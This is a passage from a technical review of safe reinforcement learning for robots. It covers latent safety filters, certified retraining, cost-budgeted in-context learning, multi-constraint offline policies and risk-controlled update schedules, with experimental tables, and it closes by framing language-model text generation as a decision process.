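| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
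| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had the best result on every measure, but it failed in 10 runs against 14 for SQRL at a threshold of 0.1, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Nakamura and colleagues emphasise how sensitive SQRL is to its threshold. Halving the threshold raised the share of unfinished runs from 4 to 70 per cent. But they report the latent filter at only one threshold, so the table doesn't show whether it is less sensitive.

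The third experiment used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The 1,300 recordings showed 1,000 random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. When a remote operator grabbed the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter stopped the movement. It slowed the arm when the operator swung the bag from side to side, and did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

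Nakamura and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad policy to imitate an expert who lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. When the bag was open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle and the other was 24 per cent of the bag, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85 per cent. The researchers counted spills but not completed lifts, so it is unclear how often the filtered policy still picked up the bag.

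A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests the filter rarely interferes with good behaviour.

A filter that switches to its fallback policy at the last moment can still disrupt a task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) replaces the switch with smooth corrections to the proposed action. Smooth corrections need a value that changes gradually as the robot nears danger, which the usual training methods don't produce. In simulation and on a real arm, the smooth filter doubled the share of completed tasks compared with earlier switching filters.

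### Showing the robot what to avoid

A latent safety filter protects only against the kind of failure its designers labeled. To cover a new hazard, they have to label images and learn another value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the hazard while the robot is in use. For example, if the image shows chocolates in one corner of a table, an arm sweeping the table must keep them out of that corner. The image has the same purpose as the hazard map that operators give to a library of old policies, but *AnySafe* uses it to adapt a single filter.

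The filter needs to measure how close the current scene is to the one in the image. Agrawal and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers and gives 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite ones. Comparing raw latent states gave poor results because they contain much that is unrelated to the hazard. A small network, the projector, therefore converts each latent state before the comparison. It learns from pairs of images whose similarity is known, based on the distance between the two cars in the simulation and on the objects' pixel positions in the sweeping task.

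These labels limit what the user can ask for. The user can choose any corner of the table, but the designers have already decided that the hazard depends on the position of the objects. If the image showed a broken glass, the filter would probably treat it as a place to keep objects away from and would not represent breakage.

The margin is the negative of the similarity, so it falls as the scene approaches the hazard. A scene counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold δ. Agrawal and colleagues set δ by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs only a set of labelled examples and no assumption about the shape of their distribution. People collect pairs of images that should count as similar, and the program calculates the margin of each pair. For N pairs and a target recall of 1 − α, the threshold is the margin in position

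⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

when the program sorts them from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 similar pairs and a target of 90 per cent, this is the 90th smallest margin, which corresponds to the tenth-lowest similarity.

If a new similar pair comes from the same source as the other 99, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The margin therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original margins, in which case the filter recognises the pair as a failure. For a recall of 99 per cent, the threshold would be the largest of the 99 margins, which makes the failure set bigger. For 99.5 per cent, the program would need at least 199 pairs.

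To train one filter for many hazards, the program chooses a random recorded image as the hazard for each simulated run. The value function takes the current latent state and the hazard image's latent state as inputs. At deployment, the filter encodes the user's image the same way and permits an action if the predicted value is above δ. Users can change δ without retraining. Lowering every margin by some amount lowers every exact value by the same amount, because minima and maxima shift with their inputs.

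### How well AnySafe adapts

Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter on the simulated car with 50 images of different hazard positions. They also tested the fallback policy from 250 starting states that were safe according to the exact solution:

| Filter | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states recognised | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state known, one obstacle | 3.0% | 98.2% | 96.0% |
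| True state known, any obstacle | 5.0% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Images, one obstacle | 4.1% | 97.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 96.6% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 99.1% | 83.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AnySafe performs about as well as a filter trained for one obstacle. This holds for the fallback policy, but AnySafe missed twice as many unsafe states as that filter. Without the projector, AnySafe missed almost half of the unsafe states but still had an F1 score of 0.933, because "safe" is again the positive class.

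The value function still needs the full latent state. When it received only the projected states, the share of starting states from which the car was kept safe fell from 92.4 to 50.4 per cent. The projector keeps the car's position but drops its heading. At 0.9 m from the obstacle's centre, a car facing away is safe, but one facing the obstacle can no longer be kept safe.

Calibration controlled the size of the danger zone. When "similar" was defined in the calibration sets as within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m, the car's closest approach to the hazard averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m respectively. Each average exceeded the required distance, but the car still entered the failure set in 8 to 12 per cent of runs.

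For the sweeping task, the real arm's world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 300 of which had labels for the projector. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeps that pushed objects towards a forbidden region and replayed them through the filter. The objects came closer than the permitted distance less than 2 per cent of the time. A set of three ordinary latent filters, each trained for one region of the table, did worse, unsurprisingly, because many of the hazards lay outside or between those regions. When the image showed objects between two of the regions, AnySafe detected the hazard but none of the ordinary filters did.

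In 15 replays at each setting, the arm also kept objects farther from the forbidden region when the calibration was stricter, with a target recall of 99 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

### Where the calibration stops

The conformal guarantee covers the similarity score but not the value function, which predicts whether the robot can still avoid the hazard. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to both and assume that errors in the value function are small. In the car experiment, they calibrated the similarity score to recognise 99.5 per cent of failures, yet the finished filter classified 8.2 per cent of unsafe states as safe. To calibrate the value function directly, they would need examples of states from which failure is unavoidable, and these are much harder to label than visible failures.

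The recall is also an average over hazards. If no more than a fifth of the examples lie at the edge of the table, the filter can miss half of the failures there and still reach 90 per cent overall by recognising every failure in the middle. A user who chooses the edge would then get much less protection than 90 per cent.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AnySafe can adapt only to hazards that resemble images in its world model's training data. Latent safety filters generally depend on their world model's training data. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the car's training data, the filter became too cautious and classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

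Missing data can also make a filter overconfident. The Skittles filter worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&Ms. With the classic M&Ms, it intervened before the spill but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag, while the part of the model that predicts movement had learned only how a Skittles bag behaves.

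### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

A world model can also wrongly predict a safe outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car and a model whose training data never include a certain forbidden area. When the model simulates the car driving into that area, the car suddenly appears in a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such simulations will rate driving into the forbidden area as harmless.

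UNISafe trains several extra networks to predict the next latent state, each with its own estimate of the noise. Their predictions should be similar where training data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. UNISafe measures this disagreement as the entropy, or spread, of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The subtraction cancels out noise that all the networks predict.

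For example, suppose two networks each predict one number with the same standard deviation. The entropy measure that Seo and colleagues use gives a disagreement of 0 if the predictions coincide, 0.38 if they are two standard deviations apart, and close to 0.69 if they are very far apart.

The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε:

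margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The rest of the reachability calculation stays the same. The filter therefore learns to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar situations later, as well as actions that are unfamiliar themselves.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal calibration on recordings held back from training. This limits false alarms by guaranteeing, with a chosen probability, that no more than a small share of the steps in a new, similar recording will exceed ε. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar hazards, because nobody has a representative sample of them.

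In a car test where the training data contained no failures, UNISafe recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe ones. A simpler measure, the variance between the networks' predictions, did almost as well, recognising 97 per cent of unsafe states and 88 per cent of safe ones. Another method, which checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar, recognised 56 per cent of unsafe states, because a safe state predicted in error can still look familiar. The threshold mattered more than the choice between the two better measures. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3, UNISafe recognised only 43 per cent of unsafe states.

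They then tested a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe failed in 20 per cent of episodes, a third fewer than the ordinary latent filter, and succeeded more often. Leaving the arm parked in a third of episodes and using the ordinary filter in the rest would also give a 20 per cent failure rate, but only 45 per cent of episodes would succeed. However, UNISafe overrode the task policy in 38 per cent of steps, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary filter.

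Seo and colleagues trained the world model for a real robot arm playing Jenga on 720 recordings, including 90 in which the tower collapsed. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the ordinary filter did.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Disagreement between networks can fail to reveal a gap in the training data, because the networks may all make the same wrong prediction there. In an example from *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a car enters a slippery area that makes it drive 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The networks were all trained on the same normal driving, so they make the same error, and their disagreement stays below the threshold until the car crashes.

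In the earlier car example, increasing the speed from 1 to 1.5 m/s at the same turning rate increases the turning radius from 0.8 to 1.2 m, and the car has to start turning 1.20 m from the obstacle's centre. A filter that learned at 1 m/s would intervene about 18 cm too late.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error in each prediction by comparing it with what the camera shows one step later. The filter uses its record of these errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent state, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value. With a threshold of 0.15, the filter intervenes if a state within the radius has a value of 0.05, even if the predicted state has a value of 0.30.

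The radius should cover the actual error in a chosen share of steps, which was 80 per cent in the tests. The program starts with an allowance of 0.2 for errors outside the radius. Each error outside the radius lowers the allowance by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius, and each error inside raises it by 0.01. Five errors outside the radius in a row reduce the initial allowance to zero, and the filter then uses the largest radius that the designers permit.

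This let the filter steer the slippery car away from the obstacle in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Their filter had the fewest failures under ordinary conditions. When they gave the model delayed images or changed its time step, UNISafe failed less often than their filter, but its disagreement measure, which had been too insensitive for the car, marked so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm frequently stalled.

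A real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin in 480 test runs. When the images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the proposed filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. Searching for the lowest value increased the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which was still within the 67 milliseconds available.

The filter responds only to prediction errors that have already occurred, so it can't help if the first one is fatal. Its guarantee is also weak. For 100-step runs of the tomato task, the theorem guarantees with a probability of only 75 per cent that the actual error will exceed the radius in at most 62 per cent of steps. The theorem covers prediction errors and doesn't limit the number of failed throws.

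### Hazards missing from the latent state

A filter may also fail because its latent state leaves out the hazard. Sometimes the camera can't detect the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) study a robot that must lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheats. A filter has to act early because the wax keeps melting for a while after the pan leaves the hotplate. Ordinary video doesn't show temperature, so they compare a filter that receives only video with one that also receives infrared images. In another task, the robot handles a bottle filled with rice, and the extra information comes from touch.

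A hazard that is plainly visible in an image can also be lost when the world model compresses that image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) demonstrate this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated task in which a robot has to push a ball through a maze. A block at a random place in the maze appears in the camera images. However, the world model is trained only to predict how its latent state will change, and it can do that well even if its encoder doesn't record where the block is.

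They compared three ways of building the filter. The first adds a classifier to an existing world model, as Nakamura and colleagues did for the Skittles. The second includes the safety labels in the world model's own training. The third trains a separate image encoder on the safety labels alone and leaves the world model unchanged. Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three to accept no more than 2 per cent of unsafe actions:

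| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions near the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Labels in world-model training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Overlap measures how badly a latent state mixes safe and unsafe situations. The program sorts similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains 90 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones, a filter that treats all actions in a cell alike has to refuse all 100 to stop the 10. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. It is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse to avoid accepting any unsafe action in the data. The filters in the experiment can treat actions in the same cell differently, which is why they refused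 fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

All three designs met the calibration target to within sampling error, accepting about 2 per cent of unsafe actions overall. The first design accepted 15.3 per cent of the actions made unsafe by the block, but its overall rate stayed low because most unsafe actions in the maze involve the walls, which it handled well. Mootz and colleagues also tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The first design classified the push the same way in both scenes of every pair. The separate encoder classified it correctly in both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs.

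AnySafe shares the first design's structural weakness because its projector works on the latent state of an existing world model. If the encoder has left an object out of that state, the projector can't recover it, no matter how many labelled pairs it learns from.

With the separate encoder, the robot also reached as many goals as it did without any filter. The share of episodes that ended with the ball touching a wall fell from 37 to 6 per cent, and the share that ended with it touching the block fell from 11 to 1 per cent. The other two designs had wall contacts in at most 1 per cent of episodes, but mostly because they stopped the ball before it made much progress. The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The calibration also used random pushes, while at deployment the filter has to evaluate a planner's pushes, which may go wrong in different ways.

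## Changing a deployed policy under safety limits

Safety filters and libraries of frozen policies leave the policies unchanged, but designers sometimes want a deployed policy to adapt, for example when a warehouse moves its packing stations. They can continue training it on the new layout, but a neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at the old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A robot that had learned to keep away from a stairwell might start driving towards it again, even though the stairwell is still in the same place.

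To prevent this, designers can limit how much the parameters change during retraining, or freeze the parameters and let the policy adapt through its input.

### A safe region of parameters

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) takes the first approach. Before retraining, it calculates how far each parameter can move without making the policy unsafe on the old task.

The designers list the unsafe states (the failure set), such as a hole in a frozen lake. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step, and safe otherwise. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there is unsafe. For example, on a square next to a hole, moving towards the hole is unsafe, but the other three moves may be safe. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every safety-critical state.

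The program uses interval bound propagation to check a whole range of parameter values at once. This method replaces each parameter with an interval and calculates the resulting range of every output. If an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Repeating this through all the layers gives lower and upper limits on each action's score. These limits get looser with each layer, so a deeper network tends to have a smaller certified region.

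The program then widens the intervals as far as it can while keeping the combined probability of the safe actions above M/(1 + M) in any safety-critical state with at most M safe actions. With three safe actions, the threshold is ¾. The most probable safe action then has a probability above ¼, while the unsafe actions together have less than ¼, so the policy's most probable action must be safe. A simple majority would not be enough. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe actions total 0.61, but the policy still picks the unsafe one.

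The result is a box around the old parameters that gives each one an allowed range. Retraining can use any gradient-based algorithm. After every update, the program moves any parameter outside its range back to the nearest limit. If a weight may vary between 0.42 and 0.58 and an update sets it to 0.63, the program resets it to 0.58. Every version of the policy during retraining therefore stays safe on the old task.

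### What the certificate covers

The proof requires a finite set of states and actions, a safe action in every safety-critical state, and a policy that always takes its most probable action. If the agent sampled its actions instead, it could still pick an unsafe one. Looking one step ahead is enough because every state next to a failure has a safe action, so no state is irrecoverable. A car that needs 25 m to stop but is 24 m from a wall violates this assumption, so its designers would have to label as unsafe the earlier actions that made the crash unavoidable.

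The old policy must also be safe before the calculation starts. If the designers marked a new wet patch as unsafe and the policy drove through it, the method would return no region. SafeAdapt can preserve a policy's avoidance of a hazard, but the policy must first learn to avoid that hazard by some other method.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the holes are in different places in the new task. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and leave the poisoned ones, which also change places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. The table shows how safely the retrained policies behaved when they returned to the old task, averaged over ten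 training runs:

| Method | Frozen Lake, critical states handled safely | Frozen Lake, safe runs | Poisoned Apple, critical states handled safely | Poisoned Apple, safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Frozen Lake, ordinary retraining damaged the policy's behaviour in only 12 per cent of the critical states, but 90 per cent of runs became unsafe, presumably because the agent's usual path passes through those states. In Poisoned Apple, the damage was in states the agent did not visit, so every run was safe with all three methods. The certificate covers both cases because it applies to every critical state, wherever the agent starts.

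The safety constraint did little to hinder learning in these tests. All three methods learned the new Frozen Lake task perfectly, and SafeAdapt matched ordinary retraining on the new Poisoned Apple task. On an eight-by-eight lake with a different layout, SafeAdapt reached the goal in 88 per cent of runs on both the old task and the new one. But the constraint did not always preserve performance on the old task. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary retraining.

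The certificate does not cover the holes in the new task. The retrained agent avoided them when it reached its goal, but it learned where they were through trial and error, with no protection against falling in. In the warehouse example, the certificate would cover the stairwell the robot already avoids, but not a hazard introduced by the new layout.

Designers could also use the same labels in an action mask, which would block the unsafe actions without restricting the policy's parameters. Anisimov and colleagues object that a mask must run throughout deployment and may hide that the underlying policy no longer behaves safely on its own. SafeAdapt needs the labels only before retraining, which is an advantage if the robot can't evaluate them while it operates. If it can, a mask is simpler and restricts learning less.

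### Learning from recent history

In-context reinforcement learning keeps the policy's parameters fixed after training. The policy takes its own recent history as input, including earlier attempts at the same task, and its behaviour improves as this history grows. A robot that bumped into something in the third aisle on its first attempt can take another aisle on its second.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) added a cost budget to this approach. In its method, SCARED, the history records the cost of every step as well as the reward. The user sets a budget for each episode, and the policy always receives the remaining budget as input. With a budget of 5, an agent that has hit two obstacles at a cost of 1 each has 3 left.

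The policy has to learn during training how to use this information. The training program repeatedly draws a new task and budget, lets the agent attempt the task many times in a row, and rewards it for its total return over all attempts. The expected cost of every attempt should stay within the budget, including the early ones, when the agent has the least information about the task.

A standard algorithm would use a separate adjustable penalty weight for each attempt. Moeini and colleagues found this unstable and replaced the weights with a single one, λ. If attempt k has a return of Gₖ and a cost of Cₖ, and the budget is δ, the agent maximises

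Σₖ E[Gₖ] − λ Σₖ max(0, E[Cₖ] − δ)

Suppose three attempts have expected costs of 8, 5 and 2 and the budget is 5. Only the first exceeds the budget, by 3, so the penalty is 3λ. Without the maximum, the last attempt, which is 3 below budget, would cancel this excess and the penalty would be zero. After each update, λ changes in proportion to the excess of the worst attempt. That excess is 3 here, so λ rises. It falls if every attempt is below budget.

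If this procedure converges, the resulting policy provably earns the highest return possible within the budget. The proof assumes that the program finds the best policy for each value of λ, and it doesn't show that training will converge. It also gives no bound on the cost for tasks that differ from those in training, so the evidence for safe adaptation comes from experiments.

### Tests away from the training tasks

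The simplest test is a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent sees only its own position, so it can discover an obstacle only by stepping on it. It has 50 attempts of at most 30 steps each. Two harder tasks use simulated robots in continuous space, also without sensors for the goal or the obstacles.

During training, goals and obstacles were concentrated near the centre, where the agent starts. In the tests they were concentrated near the edges, so the agent could not succeed just by interpolating between familiar layouts. The probability of placing an object at distance d from the centre was proportional to e^(−d/2) in training and e^(d/2) in the tests.

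How new the test layouts were to the agent depends on how d is defined. Moeini and colleagues specify ordinary distance, which would put the goal in the outermost ring of cells in about 18 per cent of training tasks and 62 per cent of test tasks. That is a clear shift, but the agent would have practised on many goals in that ring. Their proof that the two distributions differ, however, uses squared distance, which would put only about one training goal in 1,900 there.

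In two further tasks, a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot had to move at target speeds that were not used in training. These tests were easier because the speeds lay within the training range.

The reward rose and the cost fell over successive attempts in all five test environments. The agent also earned more reward when the user set a higher cost budget. Moeini and colleagues tested 100 budgets in each environment, between 1 and 10 in the grid, 10 and 50 in the navigation tasks, and 0 and 5 in the speed tasks. They report that the highest cost of any attempt was usually close to the budget and that nearly all attempts stayed within it.

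The larger budgets in the grid were not very demanding, since an agent that wandered evenly over all 81 cells for 30 steps would hit about nine obstacles. The test budgets also fell within the training range of 1 to 15, although the test layouts were new.

None of the rival methods adapted as reliably as SCARED. SafeMeta updates its parameters on each new task but doesn't carry its history from one attempt to the next. It earned higher returns in the speed tasks but did not reduce violations. Another method imitates recorded runs of a safe learning algorithm. It did fairly well in the grid, but its safety cost did not fall in the navigation tasks. It also needed about 4 million steps of experience for the grid, compared with 1 million for SCARED, and used a network four times as large.

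A further test supports the idea that SCARED learns from its history. The standard version can use the last 1,500 steps, enough for all 50 attempts in the grid. When Moeini and colleagues cut this to 150 steps, or five full-length attempts, SCARED performed poorly.

Learning about obstacles by hitting them is acceptable only if a hit does little damage. A robot vacuum cleaner can bump into a few chair legs on its first day in a new flat, but a delivery robot can't learn where pedestrians are by hitting them. The agent also needs a reliable cost signal after deployment, because a hit that no sensor reports isn't recorded in its history.

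### Several budgets at once

A robot may have separate limits for collisions, driving too fast and driving too slowly. If a user tightens one and relaxes another, the new combination may never have occurred in training, even if each value did separately.

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for policies that learn entirely from recordings. Such a policy often receives as inputs a target for the reward it should still earn and a budget for each cost it may still incur. If the reward target is too high for the budgets, the policy may exceed a budget to reach it. With several budgets, users can hardly tell which reward target is realistic.

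CORMA estimates the reward target itself. For each limit, a small network called an expert predicts a normal distribution over the reward still achievable given that limit's remaining budget. A router network weights the experts based on the current state and all the remaining budgets. CORMA multiplies the weighted distributions, so experts with higher weights or smaller standard deviations have more influence on the estimate.

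For example, suppose the collision expert predicts a reward of 300 with a standard deviation of 30, the speed expert predicts 200 with a standard deviation of 10, and both have a weight of ½. The combined distribution has a mean of 210, a compromise that is close to the more certain speed expert's prediction but above it. If 200 were the most the robot could earn within its speed limit, a target of 210 would be slightly too high.

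Ni and colleagues first tested CORMA on ten simulated driving, flying and pushing tasks, two with two limits and eight with three. They divided each cost by its budget and reported the highest of these ratios, so any value above 1 means that the robot broke at least one limit. Each result is an average over five training runs with 20 episodes each. These are CORMA, three variants of it and five of the ten rival methods:

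| Method | Tasks with a broken limit, out of 10 | Highest ratio of cost to budget |
|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 0 | 0.98 |
| CAPS | 3 | 1.20 |
| CCAC | 3 | 1.34 |
| CORMA with a transformer | 4 | 1.28 |
| OASIS | 5 | 1.78 |
| CORMA without experts | 6 | 1.48 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 9 | 1.91 |
| BCQ with adjustable penalties | 9 | 2.88 |
| CORMA with one expert for all limits | 10 | 1.87 |

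The competing methods struggled most when there were three limits. When a car had to drive in a circle, BCQ incurred almost three times the permitted cost for at least one hazard. Using separate experts seems to matter a great deal, since the variant with a single expert for all limits failed on every task.

CORMA's margins are narrow, however, with ratios from 0.89 to 0.98. Many individual episodes can exceed the budget even when the average is just below it. CCAC and CAPS also met the limits on seven tasks each, and on one of these CCAC earned slightly more reward than CORMA with a slightly lower cost.

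Ni and colleagues tested unseen combinations of limits on one task, in which a drone flew in a circle under three limits. They measured the distance between each new combination and the nearest familiar one as the root mean square of the relative changes in the limits. If the nearest familiar limits were 20, 20 and 20, a new combination of 20, 10 and 30 would be at a distance of √((0² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3) = 0.41. They grouped the new combinations into slight, moderate and severe changes.

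Without further training, CORMA kept all three costs within their budgets in every group, while the other methods tested exceeded the limits by larger amounts as the budgets became less familiar. This is encouraging, but one drone task isn't enough to establish whether CORMA can handle limits that conflict in other ways.

### A new budget or a new hazard

SCARED and CORMA let the user change the cost budget, but the designers decide before training what counts as a cost. Suppose a warehouse robot was trained with a cost of 1 for each bump. The manager can lower the limit from five bumps per shift to two without retraining it. But if the floor gets wet, the robot will drive across the wet patch even with a budget of zero, because only bumps count as costs.

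SCARED goes somewhat further than CORMA, because it can learn the positions of obstacles it has never met. It might learn to avoid a wet patch if the robot had a sensor that reported wet wheels as a cost. But the robot would have to drive onto the patch first, and nobody has tested whether a policy trained on one kind of cost responds sensibly to another. CORMA's tests changed only the limits. To add a fourth hazard, CORMA's designers would have to label it in the recordings, train another expert and retrain the policy that uses the remaining budgets.

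Moeini and colleagues warn that their framework doesn't remove the risk from unmodelled hazards. If operators can draw the new danger on a map or photograph it, a library of frozen policies or an image-based filter may suit them better than a new budget.

### Limits that change with the traffic

Sometimes the hazard stays the same but the right limit changes. A gap between cars that is safe in light traffic may be too small among aggressive drivers. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes LILAC+, a system that adjusts such limits as conditions drift.

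LILAC+ describes the current conditions with a few variables, in this case traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. It also forecasts how these conditions will change, based on how often each set of conditions has followed another. The forecast affects the car's limits in three ways.

First, LILAC+ sets the minimum gaps, the time to collision and the maximum closing speed to suit the current and expected traffic. Second, it estimates whether the car can adapt in time. It divides the expected rate of change by the fastest change from which the car has recently recovered without an emergency action. If this ratio, ρ, exceeds 1, it tightens the limits further. Third, it divides the remaining cost budget B over the N steps that remain:

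limit per step = (B/N) × 1 / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1))

Here R is the predicted level of risk, and the designers choose the weights α and β. With a budget of 10 and 50 steps left, the basic allowance is 0.2 per step. If the predicted risk and the shortage of time each add 0.5 to the denominator, the allowance falls to 0.1.

This conversion can be stricter than the original budget. If each violation has a cost of 1, an allowance of 0.2 forbids any violation, although the budget would have permitted ten. The allowance makes more sense for costs that come in small amounts, such as seconds spent too close to another car.

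The policy's proposed action must pass all three checks, or LILAC+ replaces it. Tomashevskiy tested this in a simulator where a car has to merge onto a motorway while the traffic changes. The results are averages over 30 runs:

| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 165.1 | 177.6 | 1,857 |
| Fixed limits | 4.8 | 119.5 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 | 1,913 |

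Fixed limits already removed 97 per cent of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the rest but lost another 8 per cent of the reward. A stricter set of fixed limits might have achieved something similar, but the comparison includes only one set. However, LILAC+ had fewer violations than the fixed limits despite leaving less clearance overall, which is some evidence that it was cautious at the right moments rather than just stricter.

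The test was also easier than real traffic because the program read the current conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer from its sensors that other drivers had become more aggressive, and an error would lead to the wrong limits. Tomashevskiy lists this dependence on knowing the current conditions as a limitation, along with abrupt changes that the forecast misses and situations where no permitted action remains.

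LILAC+ can change how far the car stays from other cars, but the designers still decide that collisions are the danger. If the road ices over and LILAC+ has no variable for grip, it has no basis for increasing that distance.

### Scheduling updates by value

Developers have to decide when to release even a well-designed update. A policy trained on more data is usually better, but chance variation in the data can make a particular version worse than the one in use. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) calculates a release schedule in advance. One motivation is US Food and Drug Administration guidance that lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices specify in advance how they will develop and evaluate expected changes.

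An update is unsafe here if the new policy has a lower average value in the target population than the policy it replaces. The update schedule should achieve the highest average value while keeping the expected number of unsafe updates within a set limit.

Suppose a hospital trains a new version of a treatment policy every month for four months, and the versions have average values of 10, 12, 13 and 14. The chance that a version is worse than the one before it is 20 per cent for the second, 25 per cent for the third and 30 per cent for the fourth. If the hospital releases every version, the average value over the four months is 12.25 and the expected number of unsafe updates is 0.75. If the fourth version has only a 12 per cent chance of being worse than the second, the hospital can skip the third and keep using the second for another month. This lowers the average value to 12 and the expected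 number of unsafe updates to 0.32.

The program treats each policy version as a point and each possible replacement as an arrow with a value and a risk. It uses dynamic programming to find the most valuable path within the risk budget. The expected number of unsafe updates is the sum of the individual risks, even if they are related. To estimate the values and risks, Zhou and colleagues train policies on many past sequences of data and compare the versions. Errors in these estimates can produce a schedule whose actual risk exceeds the budget.

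Waiting makes an update safer because the improvement grows faster than the noise. In their mathematical model, the chance that a version released after h periods is worse than its predecessor is

Φ(−μ√h / σ)

where μ is the average improvement per period, σ is its variability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is half of σ, the chance is 16 per cent after four periods and 2 per cent after 16. If the variability doubles, the developers have to wait four times as long for the same risk. In experiments with synthetic data and records from a large stroke trial, the calculated schedules achieved higher value than regular updates under the same estimated risk budget.

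This protects users from updates that make the service worse on average. However, the method assumes that the population stays the same, so the schedule would not respond to the kind of drift that LILAC+ tracks. The method also counts every decline as one unsafe update, regardless of its size.

A hazard that doesn't lower the average value goes unnoticed. In the insulin tests, for example, the risk-gated controller kept adults' glucose in range for longer than PPO did, but it also left them with low blood sugar for almost twice as long. If the value is time in range, replacing PPO with the risk-gated controller counts as a safe update. In the two-route example, switching from Route B, which has no danger zone, to Route A counts as safe because the return rises, and switching back counts as unsafe.

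Developers could instead label each arrow with the probability that the new version makes a named hazard more likely. The program could still add these risks along a path. But the proof that it is enough to consider the newest version at each update depends on measuring safety by value. The developers might therefore also have to consider older versions that are less effective but avoid the hazard.

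## Harmful outputs of language models

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws the token that marks the end. This is a Markov decision process in which the state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's set of probabilities. The transitions are simpler than a robot's, because the next state is the old text with one more token. Unlike an insulin pump, which can't take back a dose, a program can therefore try out several continuations and discard the bad ones before the user sees them.

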